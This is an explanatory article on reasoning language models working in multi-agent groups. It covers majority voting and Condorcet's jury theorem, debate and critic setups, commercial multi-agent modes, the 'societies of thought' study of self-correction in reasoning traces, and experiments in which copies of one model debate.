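# Reasoning language models in multi-agent systems: deliberation, critique and diversity of answers

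## Reasoning models, agents and the ways of combining answers

A reasoning language model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A multi-agent system runs several language models, or several copies of one model, on the same task and combines their output. Researchers first developed multi-agent methods for chatbots that replied immediately, hoping that a group would catch mistakes that a single chatbot missed. Reasoning models already review their own work within one response, so researchers are now testing how much a group of them improves on a single one, and when its members lead each other into error. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

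In this literature, an agent is one running instance of a model, with its own instructions and its own context (the text available to the model when it writes). Three agents may be three copies of one model or three models from different companies.

### What makes a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which means training it further on requests paired with good responses. An instruction-tuned model usually begins its reply at once, with at most a few lines of working. A reasoning model goes through an additional stage of reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at problems with known answers and the training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers.

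The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company took mathematics, coding and logic questions and drew 16 attempts at each. An automatic check scored the final answer, and also whether the reasoning and the answer stood between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question, giving attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

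$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, although the content of the reasoning was not itself rewarded.

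Even so, the model's reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work, start over and try alternative methods. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace.

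A thinking budget limits the length of the trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes. The model turned out to be able to answer from an unfinished trace, so a user can cut the thinking short. Cutting it too short can sharply lower accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics with a cap of 256 tokens on the whole output. The model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it, because 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap. Thinking matched non-thinking only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. On harder work, even capped thinking can help. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of teamwork around a simulated bomb, teams running Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped teams ran out of time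 less often than the teams without thinking, but took slightly more wrong actions.

Commercial models let users set the reasoning budget. OpenAI offers levels of reasoning effort from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for these tokens but cannot read them. This is an obstacle to research on groups of agents, because an outside experimenter can pass an OpenAI model's answer to another agent but not its trace.

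### Four arrangements and one question

A word problem can be used to compare the ways of combining agents. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

The simplest way to combine answers is to take a majority vote over independent attempts. For example, three agents work on the problem without seeing each other's output. If two answer 595 and one answers 225, the group's answer is 595. When all the attempts are samples from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency.

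In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. The method dates from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which copies of ChatGPT exchanged and updated their solutions. In the paper's treasure chest problem, one agent guessed that there were 40 rubies and got a total of 225, while the other got 595. In the second round, the first agent adopted the other's figure of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave a total of 560. In the third round, both answered 595.

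In that exchange, the agent with the right answer showed resistance by keeping it after reading a wrong one, and the other agent showed receptivity by giving up its wrong answer after reading the right one. A debate needs both abilities, and an instruction that raises one may well lower the other. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", and got longer debates and better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn.

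A multi-agent system needs a way to choose a final answer when its agents still disagree after the last round. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems use a majority vote, a judge (one agent with the power to decide) or consensus, meaning that no agent objects.

In another arrangement, a solver proposes an answer, here 560, and a critic receives the question and the proposed solution and looks for errors. The critic finds one in the line about emeralds, where the solver wrote 245 for twice 140 instead of 280, and the solver corrects it. An agent that only judges whether a solution is right is called a verifier. Using a critic helps when checking is easier than solving, but the critic can accept a wrong solution or persuade the solver to abandon a right one.

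Finally, a lead agent can split a task into parts, hand them to other agents and assemble the results. This is awkward in the treasure chest example, because an agent counting the emeralds would have to wait for the one counting the rubies. A request to compare the gem trade in five countries would be much easier to divide.

### Multi-agent modes on sale

Two large developers sell multi-agent systems with a lead agent. One is SpaceXSI, formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI. Chu (2026) reported the latest name change in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. According to SpaceXSI's documentation page *Multi Agent*, last updated on November 24, 2026, customers of the model grok-4.20-multi-agent choose 4 or 16 agents, which "discuss and collaborate" on the request, and a leader writes the final answer. The company bills for every token the agents consume, including the leader's.

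In its documentation, SpaceXSI describes the agents as specialists in tasks such as searching the web or analyzing data, but does not disclose whether they share one underlying model, how their instructions differ, or what the leader does when they disagree. Customers receive the leader's tool calls and answer. They can also request the other agents' reasoning and output, but receive these only in encrypted form.

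OpenAI discloses more about its own mode, which is also in beta and works with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, among others. A root agent creates subagents, by default up to three at a time, and they can create further subagents. All agents use the same model and tools. OpenAI publishes the instructions it adds for each agent, which describe all team members as "equally intelligent and capable". The instructions contain no rule for resolving disagreements, and the root agent decides how to reconcile the findings. However, the messages between agents are encrypted, and customers cannot get the reasoning summaries that OpenAI otherwise offers. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, as in the treasure chest.

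OpenAI says in its guide for builders that the approach brings "higher intelligence" and speed on complex tasks that divide into parallel parts, and that the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works the same way. Its separate "pro" mode performs "more model work" on a request, but OpenAI does not explain in its guide to reasoning models whether that work involves several agents.

### The arithmetic of voting

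The mathematics of majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1.

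For three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time therefore reach 78.4%, and five reach 83.7%. By the same theorem, majority voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time on a two-option question. Three agents that are each right 40% of the time fall to 35.2%. On an open question such as the treasure chest, voting can do less harm because the wrong answers are spread over more options. If no two wrong answers coincide and a random draw breaks ties, three 40% agents reach 49.6%.

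The gain from voting depends mostly on the assumption that the agents answer independently. Suppose that the three 70% agents repeat one shared draw 90% of the time and answer independently in the remaining 10%. Their majority is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.784, or 70.8%, so the gain over one agent shrinks from 8.4 points to 0.8. Adding more agents hardly helps, since even an unlimited number could not exceed 73%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same kind of lower limit on the error rate of large committees from a more realistic model.

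Error correlation measures how far two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example it is 0.9. Effective team size converts the correlation $\rho$ into a number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the actual group. For three agents it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho},$$

which here comes to 1.07. The example is not far-fetched, since *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured 1.03 for three models from different companies that made calls on stocks.

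Agents can make the same errors without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a problem, correlate the votes of people who never meet. Repeated samples from one model are an extreme case. A majority vote over 16 samples raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%, whereas 16 independent voters who were each right 77.9% of the time on every question would have reached about 99%. The shortfall arises because 77.9% is an average over easy and hard questions. The samples for any one question are independent draws, but on a hard question each draw may be far more likely to produce a certain wrong answer than the right one, in which case adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

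Two more quantities describe a group's answers before they are combined. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right, which is the score a perfect selector would get. The co-failure rate, β, is the remaining share, on which every agent is wrong. For three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, β is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and oracle accuracy is 97.3%.

| Group | Majority right | Oracle accuracy | Right when unanimous |
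|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents at 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Five independent agents at 70% | 83.7% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Three agents at 70%, one shared draw 90% of the time | 70.8% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Three independent agents at 40%, two options | 35.2% | 78.4% | 22.9% |

For three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, oracle accuracy is 19 points higher than majority-vote accuracy. Debate or criticism can narrow this gap by picking out a right answer that the vote would discard. How much a group can narrow it depends on demonstrability, which is how readily the group can recognize correct reasoning once one member has produced it. The sum 175 + 140 + 280 is highly demonstrable, unlike a judgment about a stock. A debate can also exceed oracle accuracy, because agents can write new answers. Du and colleagues showed cases in which every agent began wrong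 and the group ended right.

The last column of the table is relevant to how far a user should trust agreement. Unanimity is good evidence when the agents are independent, but little more than one agent's opinion when they share most of their errors. Disagreement is not in itself a sign of trouble. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions.

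### Three things called diversity

Much of the literature recommends diversity because the gain from a group depends on its members making different mistakes, but "diversity" refers to three quite different interventions.

Sampling the same model repeatedly is the cheapest way to get varied answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, so two runs on the treasure chest problem can reason differently. This variation helps with mistakes that occur in only some runs, but it can't help much with a misconception that affects every run.

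Personas give copies of the same model different instructions. A designer might tell one copy to act as a skeptic and another as a mathematician, or assign the roles of programmer and tester. The text in each agent's context differs, but the knowledge and habits the model acquired in training stay the same. All agents in OpenAI's multi-agent mode run on one model, so their diversity can come only from differing instructions and random sampling.

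Different underlying models, such as one from Google and one from DeepSeek, also differ in training. Tillmann notes that in some papers the mix of model families is the main source of the improvement. But developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, so models from different developers may fail on the same questions. Members of a mixed group also differ in ability, and two weaker agents can outvote a stronger one.

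### Matched compute

A group of agents nearly always uses more computation than a single agent. In a debate with $n$ agents and $r$ rounds, the agents write $nr$ responses. If each agent reads all the others' responses from the previous round, there are $n(n-1)(r-1)$ readings in total. Over two rounds, three agents write 6 responses and do 6 readings, while 16 agents write 32 responses and do 240 readings.

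A comparison has matched compute when the single agent and the group have the same budget of tokens or money. Otherwise, an experimenter cannot tell whether an improvement came from the interaction or from the additional computation, which a single agent could have used for a longer trace or for more samples and a vote. In an early study using grade-school mathematics, Du and colleagues reported 77% for one agent, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate with three agents and two rounds. Debate gained eight points over the single agent but only four over the vote, and four points is about as large as the uncertainty reported for each score. Du and colleagues acknowledged that debate uses more computation, but they did not give the single agent the same budget.

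An equal token budget does not guarantee a fair test either. *The Coupling Tax* capped both modes of Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens, and the result mostly measured how often the cap cut off a trace. Splitting a tight total budget among a group of reasoning models makes this problem worse, because each model has only a fraction of the tokens in which to finish thinking.

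## Argument inside a single model's reasoning

A reasoning model can correct itself partway through a trace. For example, it may write that a treasure chest holds 245 emeralds, then write "wait" and recalculate. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that such passages belong to something like a conversation, in which the model questions and corrects itself from several perspectives. They argue that reinforcement learning leads models to write this "society of thought", and that it explains part of reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. If they are right, a single reasoning model already gets some of the benefit that designers hope to get from a debate between models.

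### Counting questions, shifts and conflicts

The team, from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, collected 8,262 problems from benchmarks in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They gave these to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The models in each pair share their origins, but the second is instruction-tuned and does not normally produce a reasoning trace, so the team prompted it to reason step by step before answering.

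Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then acted as judge and counted four behaviors in every trace:

- question and answer, where the text poses a question and later answers it;
- perspective shift, a move to a different idea, assumption or approach;
- conflict of perspectives, meaning disagreement or correction, as in "Wait, that can't be right";
- reconciliation, where the text combines conflicting views.

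Reasoning models write longer traces, and a longer text has more room for everything. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated a regression of the form

$$Y_{im} = \beta_m + \gamma \log(\text{length}_{im}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{im},$$

where $Y_{im}$ is 1 if model $m$'s trace on problem $i$ shows the behavior more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu_i$ absorbs whatever is peculiar to the problem, such as its difficulty. The coefficient $\beta_m$ is then the gap between a reasoning model and its counterpart on the same problem at the same length.

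| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 points (not significant) | +29.3 points |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

Most of these gaps are large, and because the comparison controls for length, they are hard to attribute to longer traces. The exception is conflict, the behavior that most resembles a debate, in the larger pair of models. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, averages about twice as many conflicts per trace as DeepSeek-V3 (3.19 against 1.50), but at equal length the two models are about equally likely to show more than one conflict.

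The judge also looked for roles psychologists use to describe small groups, such as asking for information, agreeing and disagreeing. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained 2.67 requests for information or clarification on average, compared with 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3's. Antagonism and solidarity were close to zero in every model. Much of what the study classes as negative emotion is expressed uncertainty.

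The behaviors were more frequent on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about six conflicts on a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false logic expressions. These averages are not adjusted for trace length, and harder problems presumably produce longer traces.

### How many voices?

In a separate step, the judge counted the perspectives in each trace, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one, described its expertise, and assigned every passage to one of them. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a largely favorable review on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the published chart that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and non-reasoning models 1.4.

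Kim and colleagues validated the judge on 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names, merged the text into a single block, and asked the judge how many people were talking. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. These results are good evidence that the judge can tell speakers apart in a text that has several.

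The test is weaker evidence about a text that may have only one speaker, because every debate in it had more than one. A person working through a problem alone also writes "but" and "let me check". The judge's instructions list both phrases as possible signs of a new perspective, along with "wait" and shifts from calculation to verification or error correction. Under these instructions, a trace that checks its own arithmetic can count as two perspectives even if it doesn't otherwise resemble a conversation.

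One published example shows the difficulty. The models were asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." DeepSeek-R1 tried many versions, rejected "deep-seated" because it added a new idea and "cast" because it was too weak, and settled on "hurled" and "flames". The judge found seven perspectives in this trace, including a creative one and one concerned with preserving the original meaning. DeepSeek-V3 considered a few synonyms in one paragraph and chose the same two words. The judge found only one perspective in that trace, yet also counted two perspective shifts and a conflict.

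The personality scores are even weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues report that the voices in reasoning models' traces differ more from one another in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, than those in the other models' traces. They checked the judge's descriptions of expertise against the debaters' biographies and found a moderate correlation of 0.55. The LessWrong review points out that they did not test the personality scores as rigorously.

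Researchers have described this kind of reasoning trace both as a society and as a monologue. *DialogueReason* (2025) calls the reasoning of such models mainly "monologue-style" and criticizes it for reusing fixed strategies and shifting attention unnecessarily. The researchers trained models, including QwQ, to reason as a dialogue between agents instead. These models did better than monologue models when a prompt combined several problems, which supports the idea that a dialogue format can help.

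### Turning up one feature

Counting behaviors cannot establish whether they improve the answers, so Kim and colleagues tested this by intervening inside a model while it was writing. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on text from DeepSeek-R1.

At each layer, this model represents the current token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. No single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the list as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting passages in which it is active and looking for what those passages have in common.

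For every feature, the team sampled about 50 passages of ordinary text and had a model judge whether each came from a conversation. They kept the features that were active mostly in conversations and usually within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!", because earlier research on human talk had linked expressions of surprise to shifts in perspective. A model summarized the feature as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". About 66% of its sampled passages were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

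They then added the feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h_t$ at layer 15 each time the model wrote a token:

$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d.$$

A positive strength $s$ pushes the model toward the kind of text in which the feature is active, and a negative strength pushes it away. The test was the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

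On 1,024 such puzzles the model scored 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Accuracy was lower at ±15, so the team dropped those settings. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviors after adjustment for length.

Adding a single direction, feature 30939, doubled the model's accuracy, a gain of 27.7 points. As a control, the team also steered with 300 random features that leaned toward conversation and 300 that did not. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. That is a small part of the 27.7 points, so most of the gain depends on something particular to feature 30939 and not on conversational style in general.

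One possible explanation is persistence. In a published example, the model had to reach 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one short paragraph, used numbers that were not on the list, and failed. With steering, it tried one combination after another, many of them introduced by "wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Across all the puzzles, steering added almost six checks of a result against the target per trace. Countdown is a search puzzle, so a model that tests six more candidates will solve more puzzles, whether its reasoning reads like a group discussion or one person's work. The two headline accuracies are also raw scores, not matched for compute.

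The team also looked for diversity inside the model. Steering activated a wider range of features that a model had labeled as related to personality or expertise, again after adjustment for length. But the labels were so broad that nearly half of all features counted as expertise, and one of the "personality" features that became more active responds to "words and phrases related to gambling or casino contexts".

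A wider objection is that sparse autoencoders themselves may pick up on cue words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Training penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it activates. A word such as "wait" recurs, so the autoencoder can represent it with little penalty. The rest of the reasoning varies a great deal from one passage to the next, so it would need many small features and is mostly lost.

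They then took features that other researchers' methods would select as "reasoning features" and inserted a few words associated with those features into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the words alone. They had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, and judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature.

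Ma and colleagues tested the model that Kim and colleagues steered, among others, but they used a different autoencoder and layer and didn't test feature 30939. Kim and colleagues had themselves called that feature a discourse marker, not a reasoning feature. The objection affects how to interpret the steering result because, as Ma and colleagues note, amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model write the word more often and change what follows, without the feature representing reflection. In their small trial, steering Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features left scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science unchanged or lower. Steering feature 30939 clearly helped more than that, at least on Countdown, perhaps by prompting the model to try again.

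### Training on dialogue and on monologue

The training experiments come closer to testing causation. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model (one without instruction tuning), on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was 90% for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting, with none for conversation.

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more frequent throughout, perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly changed. At step 40 the model listed combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "we" and commenting on its own lack of progress, which the judge interpreted as two personas, one calculating and one evaluating. In the published example of these personas, the model finds no solution and remarks that the puzzle might be impossible. Since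 nobody rewarded these habits, their growth suggests that they helped, or at least accompanied something that did.

The team next compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. They used a larger Qwen model to write solutions to the same problems in two formats, either as a conversation in which two to four characters with different personalities worked out the answer together or as a single voice reasoning step by step. Both sets included only solutions with correct final answers. The team trained separate copies of the small model to imitate each set, then put them through the same reinforcement learning.

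| Model and training step | After dialogue | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study, according to the LessWrong review. That judgement is reasonable because the problems and answers were the same, so the advantage must come from how the solutions were written. An unprepared Qwen model had reached only 6% at step 40, according to the review's reading of the charts. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. The two Qwen versions ended at almost the same accuracy, but the Llama versions did not. Kim and colleagues write in one place that the dialogue-trained models reach a higher final level, but in the chart's caption they write that "both eventually converge".

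The dialogues and monologues also differed in more than the number of speakers. In one published pair of solutions, the problem requires two numbers with no common factor whose product is 14. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rules out 2 and 7, the second objects, and the first concedes. The monologue goes straight to the right pairs. The dialogues were written under instructions that disagreement could be useful, and the monologues under instructions only to reason step by step. A model trained on the dialogues could therefore learn to notice and repair errors, while one trained on such monologues would have fewer examples of this to learn from. The comparison lacked monologues in which one voice makes the same mistakes and corrects them. If a model trained on those learned as fast as one trained on the dialogues, the benefit would come from the corrections rather than the conversation.

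In a further test, models prepared with Countdown dialogues learned to classify political claims as true or false faster than unprepared models. This shows that the preparation carries over to a very different task, but the test had no monologue version for comparison. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* listed by the machine learning conference ICML makes only the safer claim of faster improvement over base models.

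### What explains the accuracy

Kim and colleagues also used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to divide the reasoning models' advantage among possible causes. They attribute more than 20% of it to conversational behaviors and social roles. The detailed coefficients are odd. Each additional question and answer goes with a 0.9-point increase in accuracy, and each additional positive expression, usually agreement, with a 2-point increase. Each additional perspective shift or conflict goes with a 0.6-point decrease.

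The reasoning models' traces contained about four more question-and-answer pairs and four more positive expressions than the other models' traces, which together add roughly 12 points. Their extra shifts and conflicts subtract about 4. By this arithmetic, agreement accounts for more of the advantage than argument does.

But the causation could easily run the other way. A model that has found a solution that passes its checks is likely to write "yes, that works", and one that is stuck will keep changing its approach. This would also explain why longer traces were less accurate in this analysis, even though models generally do better when they can reason for longer. The LessWrong reviewer notes that this kind of analysis cannot prove causation, and that the steering experiment can't exclude some unknown process that produces both the conversational text and the better answers.

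The study takes no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, though its title might suggest otherwise. The LessWrong review adds a more modest possibility, that models have merely learned which patterns of speech are useful and repeat them. The study also acknowledges that its training experiments used small models on simple tasks. The steering result is based on one 8-billion-parameter model and one arithmetic game.

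The evidence for self-correction is therefore stronger than the evidence for a society of voices within the model. Reasoning models question and revise their work far more than their instruction-tuned counterparts, they learn to do so without being directly rewarded for it, and small models learn faster from examples that include it. Whether self-correction requires several voices is still an open question.

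### A hypothesis about groups

Kim and colleagues did not have separate models exchange messages, so any implications of their findings for multi-agent systems are conjecture. They are optimistic, though, and suggest forming groups of agents with diverse perspectives, personalities and expertise.

A less encouraging hypothesis also fits their results. A reasoning model has usually raised several objections to its own answer before anyone else reads it. A copy of the model had the same training, so it would often repeat objections that the trace has already dealt with. If so, debate between copies should help reasoning models less than it helped chatbots that answered immediately.

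There is also reason to doubt this, because a model's earlier mistakes stay in its context as it reasons, and it may go on building on them. A separate copy starts from the question alone and may take a different route. It would then be most useful when the first model has settled early on a wrong approach, and least useful when that model has already considered the alternatives and rejected them.

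## Copies of one reasoning model debating each other

A group of copies of one model can beat a single copy because the group can vote, because each copy gets another try at the question, or because the copies learn from each other. Only the last requires a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) designed an experiment to separate these three effects.

### Debate and two controls

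Groups of ten copies debated for three rounds. In the first round, each copy answered alone. In the second and third, each copy saw its own previous answer and those of the other nine, with their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasons. The instructions were to evaluate these carefully because "they may be wrong". The most common answer in the third round became the group's answer.

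In one control, isolated self-correction, ten copies received the same instructions to revise, but each saw only its own previous answer, and the ten voted at the end. In the other control, the copies read reasons written about unrelated problems. If debate works because of the content of the other copies' responses to the question, it should beat both controls.

The main experiment tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in grade-school word problems with large, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard has four-option questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

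| Model and benchmark | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
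| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

The controls suggest that debate itself did not cause the gain in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM-Hard. Accuracy more than doubled with debate, but it was slightly higher when copies never read each other's output and when they read about other problems. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

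Much of the improvement over one agent probably came from extra thinking. The instructions limited each answer to four lines of reasoning. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B to work at length and check its results, it scored 43.5% on GSM-Hard using only 630 tokens.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is the clearest case of debate doing harm. In 100 cases, its self-correcting group answered correctly and its debating group did not, and in 56 of them a majority of the debaters had started with the right answer. But a token limit can exaggerate this kind of harm. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens, reading the others' reasons made Ministral write so much that 82% of its final answers were cut off. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced debate's deficit from 26 points to 3.

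### The same test in thinking mode

Bertalanič and Fortuna then repeated the test with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, using 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Vote of ten before any revision | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Vote after self-correction | 73.6% | 87.0% |
| Vote after debate | 72.0% | 90.0% |
| Oracle accuracy before any revision | 75.0% | 93.0% |
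| Oracle accuracy after self-correction | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Oracle accuracy after debate | 73.0% | 91.0% |

Self-correction, which had helped the other models a lot, raised the vote's score by at most one point, as one would expect if a reasoning model has already done most of its checking in its trace. Debate lowered the score by one point on GSM-Hard and raised it by four on MMLU-Hard. With only 100 questions, each score is uncertain by six to nine points either way, so neither change is firm evidence.

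Debate also had less room to improve accuracy on GSM-Hard than on MMLU-Hard. Copies of a model can correct few of each other's mistakes when they nearly always succeed or fail together. On GSM-Hard, the first vote was right on 73% of questions and at least one copy was right on 75%, so a perfect judge of the ten answers could have gained only two points. On MMLU-Hard, a perfect judge could have gained seven.

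On MMLU-Hard, one agent used 1,473 tokens per question and the debate used 21,472, or 14.6 times as many, for a gain of five points. The real ratio is probably higher, because the reported figures seem to cover only the last round. The figure for self-correction, about 13,200 tokens, is less than ten copies would need for their first answers alone. A full debate may have used closer to 58,000 tokens.

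Oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one copy answers correctly, fell by two points on both benchmarks between the first round and the last. So on at least 2% of the questions in each, some copy had the right answer at first and none had it at the end. The share is higher if the debates also produced right answers to questions that every copy had first got wrong.

The vote can improve even as correct answers are lost, because debate can turn a correct minority into a majority on some questions and eliminate it on others. On MMLU-Hard, the gap between the vote and oracle accuracy shrank from seven points to one because the vote improved by four points and oracle accuracy fell by two. A verifier added at the end should therefore also receive the first-round answers, since some of the correct ones may be gone by the third round.

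Qwen3-8B changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers in each round of debate, compared with 20% to 70% for the models without thinking. On MMLU-Hard, most of the changes were improvements. In the second round, 3.3% of all answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% went from right to wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna nevertheless call the model's conformity "near-total", because 93.8% to 97.4% of its answers matched the most common answer among the other copies. But this measure also counts copies that arrived at the common answer by themselves. In the second round on GSM-Hard, 93.8% of answers matched and 6.1% had changed, so at least 87.7% matched without changing, which means the measure mostly reflects agreement that existed before the debate.

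### Five copies with the variety of one

A second study by the same researchers, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), expressed such agreement as an effective team size. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that each person contributes less as a team grows.

Their formula comes from survey statistics. Suppose that $N$ agents are each right with probability $p$, and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The share of right votes then has variance

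$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For $n$ independent agents the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the formula for a team of any size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Bertalanič and Fortuna model the correlation as a function of team size, $\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation stays the same as agents are added, and the effective team size cannot exceed $1/c$. Debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard were close to this case, with $c = 0.57$, which gives a limit of about 1.75. Thirty debating copies had an effective team size of 1.8, compared with 6.1 for thirty self-correcting copies.

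For the reasoning model, the researchers ran up to five copies of Qwen3-8B on 724 MMLU-Hard questions. One copy alone was right 87.2% of the time. After debate, agreement among five copies was 0.983, meaning that 98.3% of pairs gave the same answer. The formula gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{5}{1+4\times 0.983} = 1.01.$$

The published figure of 1.02 differs slightly because it comes from a related measure based on the entropy (spread) of the answers. Self-correcting copies reached 1.11.

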